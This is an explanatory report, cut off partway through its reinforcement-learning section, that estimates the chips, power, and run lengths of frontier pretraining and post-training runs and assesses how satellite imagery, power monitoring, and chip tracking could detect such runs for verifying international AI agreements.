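# The Physical Footprint of Frontier Pretraining and Post-Training Runs, and What Can Detect It

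## Training runs, the sites that host them, and how both are measured

The physical footprint of an AI training run consists of the chips that do the arithmetic, the electricity they use, the equipment that cools them, and the time the run takes. Training a frontier model, meaning a new model at the leading edge of the field, can occupy whole complexes of buildings for weeks or months, while a small adjustment to an existing model may need only a single server. Researchers have studied these differences partly because states might one day agree to limit or supervise the largest training runs, and outsiders would then need some way to find them.

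### What the chips are doing

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are essentially very long lists of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training means adjusting those weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages, of which the first, pretraining, takes the most computing. Developers put billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model, which usually has to predict a missing or following piece, and the training software adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any task.

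Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Its simplest form, fine-tuning, continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as radiological images for a model that will help radiologists. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, called rollouts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Where a program can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or a piece of code, the cycle needs no human judge and can run for as long as the developer will pay for it. Bengio and colleagues say post-training needs only a moderate amount of computing, but they also find that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. The size of post-training therefore has to be worked out case by case.

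Inference is running a trained model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that one reply takes roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations. A training run takes far more, but popular services produce vast numbers of replies. Inference also takes place during training, because a rollout is inference whose output is then scored.

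All four activities use the same kinds of chip: graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others sell, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for itself and its cloud customers. An observer who knows only that a building holds 10,000 GPUs therefore can't tell whether they train models or serve users. In April 2026 Google announced separate chips for training and inference, whereas every earlier TPU generation had used a single chip for both (Quartz, 2026). If other designers follow, the type of chip in a building may become a clue to its use. It would be a weak clue, because Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, presents the pair as serving everything from model training to large-scale inference, and RL needs plenty of both training and inference.

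### Operations, speed and the H100-equivalent

The unit of training is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A run's total FLOP is its training compute. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier runs at around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and calculates that the whole population of the Earth, doing one operation per second each, would need about 400 million years to finish. FLOP/s, which differs from FLOP by a single letter, is a speed. A figure in FLOP describes a job, and a figure in FLOP/s describes a machine. The two meet in one formula:

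training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and it always falls short of 100%. One large reason, described in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), is that the chips in a big run compute for part of each cycle and then pause to exchange results, and every step waits for the slowest chip. A run at 30% utilization needs twice as many chips as the same run at 60%, or the same chips for twice as long. An outsider who guesses the utilization wrongly will therefore misjudge the run by the same factor.

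Chips differ in speed, so computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a common data center chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for the research group's public database of AI data centers, calculates H100e by adding up the chips' peak speeds on 8-bit numbers and dividing by 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed of one H100. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to multiply. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs use that format. Nvidia's data sheets normally quote a speed that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. That speed is double the one that applies to most work, so using it in this calculation would overstate the total.

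One H100 at full speed performs about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in a day. It would need about 1,600 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, and longer at any realistic utilization. The H100e measures theoretical computing capacity. It leaves out memory and networking, which help determine utilization, so two clusters with the same H100e can take different amounts of time to finish the same job.

### Megawatts, and which megawatts

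Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity. Engineers measure a data center's power in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. According to Ostrovsky, an average American household uses around 29,000 watt-hours a day, which is a steady draw of about 1.2 kilowatts. One megawatt would therefore supply roughly 830 homes.

Only part of a data center's electricity reaches its AI chips. IT power covers the chips, the ordinary processors and memory in their servers, and the network switches and storage that the servers depend on. Facility power adds cooling, losses in power conversion, lighting and the building's other needs. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, so a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. For many recent servers, Epoch AI estimates IT power by multiplying the chips' rated power by about 1.74, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers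 Hub* (2025) gives about 1.3 as the typical multiplier from IT power to facility power. Together, these factors imply that the chips use about 44% of the site's power, which fits Ostrovsky's remark that less than half of the power goes to the chips.

Ordinary PUE divides the energy a facility uses over a period, often a year, by the energy its IT equipment uses. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. Peak PUE uses power capacities instead, and is slightly higher because the cooling has to handle the hottest days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. For a building with 100 MW of facility power, those assumptions give 83 MW and 71 MW of IT power, which changes the estimated number of chips by about a sixth. Reading "100 MW" as facility power when the company meant IT power causes a larger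 error.

### A site is not a run

A site is a building or campus that houses AI chips. It takes a year or more to build, stands for years afterwards, and often grows in stages while part of it is already in use. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a well-documented example. Epoch AI records 206 MW of IT power there in March 2026, when two buildings were operating, and 824 MW in its latest entry, with capacity of about a million H100e.

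A run is a training job that occupies chips for days or months. It produces a file of weights and leaves the building unchanged. Runs and sites do not match one to one. Kimpson and colleagues observe that a data center "rarely runs one job at a time", and in their model of a typical load, one dominant run takes 90% of the power while four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The dominant run may not produce the finished model. Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on final runs. At the three developers with published estimates (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai), final runs took less than a quarter of all research computing.

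One run can also spread over several sites. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, published in late 2025, predicted that single-site training would remain the norm for about two years, because sites were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs and links between distant buildings add points of failure. According to Ostrovsky, if trends continue, a frontier run could need 10 gigawatts (10,000 MW) by the end of the decade, more than the roughly 7 gigawatts of the largest American power plant, and companies could join several data centers by fiber-optic cable.

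The company that owns the chips at a site is often not the one that uses them. At Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey of large AI clusters, cautions that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, because many are available remotely through the cloud. Epoch AI's database names a user for 71 of its 96 sites and marks some of those names as guesses.

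The size of a site limits how much computation it can do, because a given number of chips can perform only so many FLOP in a given number of days. If that maximum is below the total for the run an observer is worried about, the site cannot have hosted the run alone. If the maximum is higher, the site had enough capacity for the run, but that is not evidence that the run took place there.

### Why outsiders look for runs

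Interest in finding training runs comes mostly from work on international agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI may pose dangers that rival states share, such as easier access to weapons of mass destruction or the loss of human control over AI systems. A state that holds back alone weakens its own position and remains exposed to everyone else's systems, so states may accept limits only if they can check that others keep to them. The paper proposes checking by accounting for chips, because electricity has too many other uses to be the main thing counted, and data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

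*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten methods, from satellite images and whistleblowers to inspections and chips that report their own location, sorted by how much cooperation each requires. Five need none from the suspected country, including remote sensing, energy monitoring and the analysis of customs data. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of violation. A country might build a data center that an agreement forbids, or it might use a known and permitted data center for a forbidden run, such as one above an agreed limit on FLOP.

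Baker and colleagues give a fuller account, with more than 20 mechanisms in six largely independent layers. Three layers use technology at the chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They too treat hidden clusters and undeclared work on declared clusters as separate problems. They list satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to the six layers. They consider only uses of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, because they say checking anything smaller would mean intruding on modest computing facilities and even consumer hardware. Much post-training could fall below that threshold.

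### Three things an observer may want to know

An outside observer may want to know whether an undeclared site exists, how many chips a site holds, or what work the chips are doing. Satellite imagery, electricity monitoring and chip supply-chain tracking are not equally useful for each question.

Overhead images, grid data and chip sales can each help show whether a site exists. In an overhead image, cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse. A large load on the grid with no obvious customer is a reason to look closer. Chip sales provide a check on the other two methods, because chips that were sold but can't be matched to a known site must be somewhere else. By that check, the public record is far from complete. Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's deployed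 AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the remainder is probably in ordinary sites that Epoch AI has not yet researched, since it concentrates on large and recent ones, so the gap is little evidence of deliberate concealment.

The number of chips is harder to estimate. From an image, analysts count and measure the cooling units, estimate the IT power those units could support, and divide by the power needed for each chip and its share of the other equipment. They can also do this division with a power figure from electricity records. Either way, they have to know or guess the type of chip, since newer chips do more work per watt. Supply-chain records give chip counts directly, but a sale to a cloud company does not show which of its buildings received the chips. In practice, the methods depend on one another. Where Epoch AI lacks direct information about the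 hardware at a site, it infers the chip type from estimates of which chips the owner held at the time, so agreement between its figure for the site and the sales data is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two were independent.

Neither an image of a roof nor a customs record directly shows what a data center is computing, but some measurements of its electricity use can provide direct information. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a facility's total energy use into an approximate number of FLOP, but they concede that so coarse a measurement may catch only large violations. Even a more accurate total would not distinguish training from answering chatbot users, which also consumes energy. Kimpson and colleagues instead look for the regular rise and fall in power use, about once a second, that occurs when many chips compute and communicate in step. So far they have tested this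 method on simulated data. It requires a meter at the site that takes at least two readings a second, so somebody must already have found the site, and its operator or government must have allowed the meter in. Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data center to determining its use "a large leap", and satellite images are not enough to determine that use.

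## Chips, megawatts and days for pretraining at 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP

Anyone who knows a run's training compute can estimate how many chips the run needs and how much power they draw. The estimate takes three steps:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds)

IT power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14

facility power = IT power × PUE

Server power per chip is a server's total power divided by the number of AI chips in it, so it includes the ordinary processors, memory and fans. The factor 1.14 adds the network switches and other IT equipment outside the servers. Epoch AI chose it after consulting experts and studying Nvidia's reference design for a 72-chip rack, and applies it to every type of chip. For PUE, Epoch AI's default values of 1.2 and 1.4 are good enough here.

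### Three generations of chip

A run of 10^26 FLOP that has to finish in 90 days on H100s at 35% utilization needs about 18,600 chips. At 35% of its 8-bit peak speed, each H100 performs about 6.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 5.4 × 10^21 over the 90 days. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip, which the extra 14% raises to 1.45 kW. The chip itself accounts for only 700 watts of that, according to *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, a comparison of Nvidia products by the cloud company DataCrunch. The whole cluster draws 27 MW of IT power and 32 to 38 MW of facility power.

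Few developers would buy H100s for such a run now. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the newer B300 most of it. The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the company sells, among other forms, as liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs called GB200 and GB300. Nvidia (2026) lists an 8-bit speed of 10^16 FLOP/s for each GPU in the GB200 rack, but that assumes sparsity, so the figure to use is 5 × 10^15. Supermicro, which builds these racks, lists 132 kW of power supplies and an operating power of 125 to 135 kW per rack. Dividing 132 kW by 72 gives 1.83 kW per GPU, or 2.09 kW with the extra 14%. Each GPU does the work of 2.5 H100s for about 1.4 times the power. Nvidia's specifications list the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds for the GB300 rack,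 so a run on it needs the same number of chips.

Misreading a product name can double or halve an estimate. Nvidia uses "GB200" for both the rack and a two-GPU "superchip". Epoch AI has found that when industry sources refer to 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips, they usually mean 50,000 GPUs rather than 50,000 superchips.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is now shipping. Nvidia lists 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits for each Rubin GPU, without assuming sparsity. That is 3.5 times Blackwell's speed on the same basis. The ratio between the published figures is only 1.75 because Nvidia's Blackwell figure assumes sparsity. Nvidia also says that a 100 MW "AI factory" of its own design holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kW per GPU. The 100 MW probably includes cooling, so 2.5 kW is closer to facility power than to IT power.

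The table applies the formulas at 35% of 8-bit peak speed. Each cell gives the number of chips, then the power they need. The power figures are IT power for the H100 and GB200, and Nvidia's 2.5 kW per GPU for Rubin.

| Training compute | Run length | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 30 days | 5,600; 8.1 MW | 2,200; 4.6 MW | 630; 1.6 MW |
| | 90 days | 1,900; 2.7 MW | 730; 1.5 MW | 210; 0.5 MW |
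| | 365 days | 460; 0.7 MW | 180; 0.4 MW | 52; 0.1 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 30 days | 56,000; 81 MW | 22,000; 46 MW | 6,300; 16 MW |
| | 90 days | 19,000; 27 MW | 7,300; 15 MW | 2,100; 5.2 MW |
| | 365 days | 4,600; 6.7 MW | 1,800; 3.8 MW | 520; 1.3 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 30 days | 560,000; 810 MW | 220,000; 460 MW | 63,000; 160 MW |
| | 90 days | 190,000; 270 MW | 73,000; 150 MW | 21,000; 52 MW |
| | 365 days | 46,000; 67 MW | 18,000; 38 MW | 5,200; 13 MW |

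A pretraining run of 10^25 FLOP, the bottom of this range, now takes about ten GB200 racks three months. That is half the compute of the original GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, which Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

For the same amount of compute, a developer that can wait three times as long needs a third of the chips and a third of the power. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over a year needs about 25 GB200 racks drawing less than 4 MW, well under the roughly 10 MW below which searches of satellite images become unreliable. A longer run may need slightly fewer chips than this proportion implies, because a small cluster loses less time to communication and hardware failures than a very large one.

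Spreading a run over more time makes its power load smaller and steadier but does not reduce the energy it uses. On H100s, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 400 million chip-hours and 580 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of IT energy whether it lasts a month or a year. On GB200 racks it takes about 330 GWh, roughly what 31,000 American households use in a year.

Grok 4, a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), provides a check on the method. Epoch AI estimates that training it used 310 GWh and cost about $490 million at $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, which implies about 240 million H100-hours. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for which the formulas give 200 million H100-hours and 290 GWh. The formulas would give 240 million H100-hours if utilization were 29% instead of 35%. The agreement is only moderate support for the method, since Epoch AI's estimates probably rest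 on similar assumptions about the chip.

### What 16-bit arithmetic and low utilization do to the result

The table uses Epoch AI's assumption that frontier runs use 8-bit numbers, which outsiders usually can't confirm. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, assuming 16-bit arithmetic unless the developer said otherwise. Only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, used 8-bit.

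Chip design offers indirect evidence that Nvidia's largest customers no longer train mainly in 16 bits. From Blackwell to Rubin, Nvidia raised 8-bit speed by a factor of 3.5 and 16-bit speed by a factor of only 1.6, from 2.5 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Otherwise, it would have had little reason to favor 8-bit speed. A reader draws the same conclusion in a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The inference is reasonable for new frontier models but weaker for developers with older chips or less engineering skill.

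Utilization is just as uncertain. Denain and Wu use 15% to 35% for pretraining, which is lower than Epoch AI's usual values, because they assume these companies use the H800. That chip has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. The next table shows how the two assumptions affect a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP.

| Assumptions | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
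| 8-bit, 35% | 190,000; 270 MW | 73,000; 150 MW | 21,000; 52 MW |
| 8-bit, 15% | 430,000; 630 MW | 170,000; 360 MW | 49,000; 120 MW |
| 16-bit, 35% | 370,000; 540 MW | 150,000; 310 MW | 92,000; 230 MW |
| 16-bit, 15% | 870,000; 1,260 MW | 340,000; 720 MW | 210,000; 540 MW |

Switching to 16-bit arithmetic doubles the number of chips needed on the H100 and GB200. On Rubin, it more than quadruples the number and removes most of Rubin's power advantage over the GB200. Between the top and bottom rows, the same run on the same type of chip can differ almost fivefold in size, or tenfold on Rubin. An observer estimating a run's compute from its megawatts faces the same uncertainty.

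Assuming the same utilization for every chip generation may also understate the performance of newer chips. Nvidia projects that a cluster of GB200 racks trains a very large model four times as fast as the same number of H100s, though its peak speed is only 2.5 times as high. It also projects that Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200, where peak speed would suggest a little under a third. Both comparisons involve mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each piece of text and so depend heavily on fast links between chips. If the first projection is right, utilization on GB200 racks is about 1.6 times that on H100s, so a run that reached 35% on H100s would reach 56% on GB200s. These are Nvidia's own projections for a favorable case, so the true gain is probably smaller.

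### How long real runs last

Ninety days is a realistic length for a large run. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives 90 to 100 days for the original GPT-4. Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out.

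Epoch AI doesn't expect that growth to continue for long, because a developer that starts a very long run commits itself to methods and chips that soon fall behind. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms triple what a given amount of computing can achieve each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing. Together these multiply the return on a dollar by about four each year. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date. A run of d years must start d years earlier, with methods and chips that are worse by a factor of 4.05^d, so its result is proportional to

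d × 4.05^(−d)

which is largest when d = 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for the longest worthwhile run. Its 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. On the current trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's interval for that date stretches from August 2025 to September 2029.

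The limit on run length is economic and assumes a developer in a race, for whom using an old method is a disadvantage. A government that wanted a single 10^26 FLOP model and cared most about hiding the work might accept a run of a year or more, since nothing technical prevents it. The 365-day rows in the first table therefore matter more to an inspector than to a company's planners.

### How large the largest runs are

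Compute estimates for named models are less certain than the calculations based on them. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A copy of Epoch AI's list on the website *Power & grid demand* puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 next at about 4 × 10^26, then Grok 3 at about 3 × 10^26. GPT-5 is much lower, at about 6 × 10^25.

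When a developer publishes nothing useful about a model's training compute, Epoch AI starts from benchmark scores. It looks for models that score at least as well as the weakest of the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, which are all known to have taken more than 10^25 FLOP. It then estimates each candidate's training compute as well as the available information allows. This method is good at finding models that probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP but much less good at estimating by how much, because a developer with better algorithms can reach the same score with less compute.

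GPT-5 also shows that newer models do not always use more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the choice to market pressure, since a larger run would have taken OpenAI more time and compute. The article predicts that the company will return to larger runs once it has learned how to scale up post-training.

Some estimates for 2026 models are above 10^27 FLOP. The LessWrong comment on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud. The calculation starts with each company's 1 to 2 GW of computing in late 2025, of which 300 MW is a plausible share for one pretraining run. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, either of which would have a combined peak 8-bit speed of about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Three months at 40% utilization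 then gives the total.

This is an estimate of what the two companies could have done, and it uses no information from inside the runs. It assumes 300 MW, so it can't be evidence that a run of this size takes 300 MW. It is at least consistent with the longer trend. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest run would have reached 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP about seven months later, in early 2026, at that rate.

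Runs of 10^26 FLOP are no longer rare. The first model Epoch AI recorded above that line was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Those counts cover only notable, publicly announced models that involved a new training run, so they exclude variants made by post-training alone.

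### The largest sites, measured in runs

The biggest AI data centers have far more computing capacity than one of these runs requires. The three largest by power, according to Epoch AI's estimates from the end of November 2026, are all in the United States: SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee; New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses; and OpenAI's Abilene site. The last two columns of the table are for a run of 10^27 FLOP at 35% of 8-bit peak, as assumed above.

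| Site | IT power | Capacity | IT power per H100e | Time for the run on the whole site | Share of the site for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | 0.84 kW | 11 days | 13% |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 1.27 kW | 20 days | 23% |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 0.81 kW | 16 days | 18% |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, which do less 8-bit work per watt than Blackwell. The figures for Abilene and Colossus 2 are close to the 0.83 kW per H100e that the GB200 data sheets imply. A rule of thumb of one megawatt per 1,200 H100e therefore works for Blackwell sites but overstates the capacity of a site like New Carlisle by about half.

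These figures are capacities, and Epoch AI says that a site's average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The capacities are also estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about four in five of the IT power figures are off by no more than a factor of 1.4.

The ranking also changes quickly. On November 6, the same page still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) had given the same power figure in August, along with 1,112,000 H100e of Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate by 300 MW and 363,000 H100e. The added capacity alone could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about 46 days.

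Many sites below gigawatt scale could host a very large run, so an observer who watched only the handful of gigawatt sites would miss them. The sites in Epoch AI's database average about 160 MW of IT power, just enough for GB200 racks to perform 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's, or about 78,000 H100e based on Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 at the time. If its chips reached the same utilization, Horinger could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about three weeks and a 10^27 FLOP run in seven months.

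Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold growth a year. Most of the difference comes from chips that do more work per watt. Training compute has grown faster than either, at about fivefold a year, but runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year. Together, the growth in site computing capacity and run length would increase training compute 4.6-fold a year, close to the observed rate. The trends cover different years, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that developers have not needed to link distant sites to keep increasing training compute.

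### Why sites are so much larger than one run

Some of the extra capacity lets companies finish runs sooner. If the return on a dollar of training quadruples every year, it improves by about 12% a month, and a model that arrives two months late faces competitors with better methods. A company may also want to train several candidates at once. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, the largest in late 2025, could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's, a frontier run in 2023, every month, or about 70 in the time that GPT-4 took. That calculation uses 16-bit speeds and, with GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the site at 370,000 H100e, implies a utilization of nearly 50%. At 35%, the site could do about 50 runs in the time that GPT-4 took.

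Inference takes a large part of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.7 million H100e across all its sites at the end of 2025, most of it in other companies' buildings. OpenAI split its computing that year roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), after R&D took the larger share in 2024.

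Experiments take most of the R&D half. Developers test training recipes at smaller scales before a long pretraining run. A company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it makes "the large compute spend on the run", according to Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*. Developers also use computing to generate synthetic training data.

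Denain and Wu estimated that only a small share of companies' R&D computing spending goes to final runs, which produce the models they release and include post-training. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, and final runs took 9.6% of it. The share was 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. For the Chinese companies, they took total spending from pre-IPO filings and estimated the cost of each released model from its training compute, an assumed utilization, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two.

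All three figures are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more during experiments, between jobs and after failures than during a final run, which engineers have tuned to keep them busy. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Three companies are also a small sample, and only one of them was at the frontier.

Still, a rough calculation suggests that a frontier run may occupy only a small part of a fleet. If OpenAI's final runs took a tenth of its R&D computing in 2025, as they did in 2024, they used about 5% of its total computing. Five percent of 1.7 million H100e is about 87,000 H100e, which would perform 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 35% utilization. That is more than the LessWrong estimate for Mythos or Spud.

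Owners also rent out part of their largest sites. In May 2026, SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, said in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. It had just agreed to rent capacity there and at the older Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. An observer who assigned all of Colossus 2 to Grok 5 would have overestimated the run's size by at least the share that tenants were using.

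## Chips, megawatts and days for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training starts from pretrained weights, so its footprint depends on how much more training a developer chooses to do. It can take an hour on one graphics card or months in a large data center. The amount of computation depends on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the chips process and how many weights the model uses for each token.

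### Fine-tuning repeats the pretraining step on less text

A fine-tuning step works like a pretraining step. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the software calculates how a small change to each weight would have improved the predictions, and then it adjusts the weights. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about 4. This gives a rule of thumb:

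fine-tuning compute ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Active weights are the weights a model uses for each token. An ordinary model uses all its weights, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some.

The rule underestimates the computation needed to train Evon, a model for Indian languages from the company Gnani.AI. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built Evon by continuing to train Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, an openly available model with about 32 billion weights, 3.3 billion of them active. The rule predicts 20 billion FLOP per token, but the actual figure was 22.8 billion for sequences of 8,192 tokens and 40.9 billion for sequences of 131,072 tokens. Longer sequences take more work per token because some of the model's layers compare each token with the ones before it.

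Much of the computation in fine-tuning also goes to processing text that the model isn't directly trained to predict. The examples are mostly conversations, and the software scores only the assistant's side of them. In Evon's last fine-tuning stage, the chips processed 80.5 billion token positions, but only about 15 billion counted toward the weight updates. The rest were user messages, other context and padding.

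### One run, converted step by step

Developers who publish anything about the size of a post-training run tend to publish GPU-hours, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Evon's fine-tuning took about 17,205 GPU-hours on 256 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same peak speed. Raj and colleagues also recorded how fast the chips were working: 305 to 321 trillion FLOP/s each, or a little under a third of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Few published runs come with that measurement, so few convert as cleanly:

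17,205 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds = 6.2 × 10^7 chip-seconds

6.2 × 10^7 chip-seconds × 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP

17,205 GPU-hours ÷ 256 chips = 67 hours, or 2.8 days

256 chips × 1.45 kW = 370 kW of IT power

The 1.45 kW figure is for an H100 and its share of server and network power. It also applies to the H200 because both chips are rated at 700 watts. Cooling and conversion losses raise total facility power to between 450 and 520 kW. The run used about 25 megawatt-hours of IT energy, as much electricity as two or three American households use in a year.

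At the same speed per chip, a single eight-chip server drawing about 12 kW could have done this work in 90 days.

Before fine-tuning, Gnani.AI trained the model on another 1.27 trillion tokens using ordinary next-token prediction, mostly on English text and code alongside text in Indian languages. Developers call this continued pretraining, but it counts here as post-training because it starts from a finished model. It was the larger of the two stages, taking about 35,100 GPU-hours and 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Together, the stages used 5 × 10^22 FLOP, one two-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP pretraining run. The published hours exclude tests, discarded runs and unreleased experiments, so the company's actual use was higher.

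### LoRA saves memory more than arithmetic

Many developers don't adjust all the weights. In LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the software leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W with m rows and n columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns, so that the layer computes

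(W + BA)x

instead of Wx. Only A and B change during training. They hold r × (m + n) numbers, whereas W holds m × n. With m and n both 4,096 and r set to 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%.

The saving in FLOP is much smaller than that. The chips still run the whole model forward and carry the error signal back through every layer. They skip only calculating an adjustment for each original weight, which is about a third of the work, so the rule of thumb falls from 6 FLOP to about 4 per active weight per token.

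LoRA's main benefit is that fine-tuning fits on a smaller machine. Full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes for the weights at 16 bits, another 16 for the adjustments, and about 64 for the two running averages that the usual training software keeps for each weight. The total of 96 gigabytes is more than one H100 can hold. With LoRA, the adjustments and averages take up almost no memory, and the job can fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes.

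Training such a model on three passes through 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 30 million tokens in total, takes about 10^18 FLOP. That is one hundred-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. An RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a peak of about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would finish in about 11 hours at 30% utilization. The card draws up to 450 watts, and the whole computer less than a kilowatt.

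### How a reinforcement learning run works

In RL, the model produces its own training data. Inference chips generate several rollouts for each task. Once the rollouts are scored, training chips update the weights and send them to the inference chips for the next round.

Evon's RL stage used a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). At each step the model attempted 128 tasks 16 times each, which makes 2,048 rollouts. The tasks were mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions, office chores with software tools, and requests for output in a fixed format. For each rollout, the software calculated

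advantage = (its reward − the average reward of the other 15) ÷ the standard deviation of all 16

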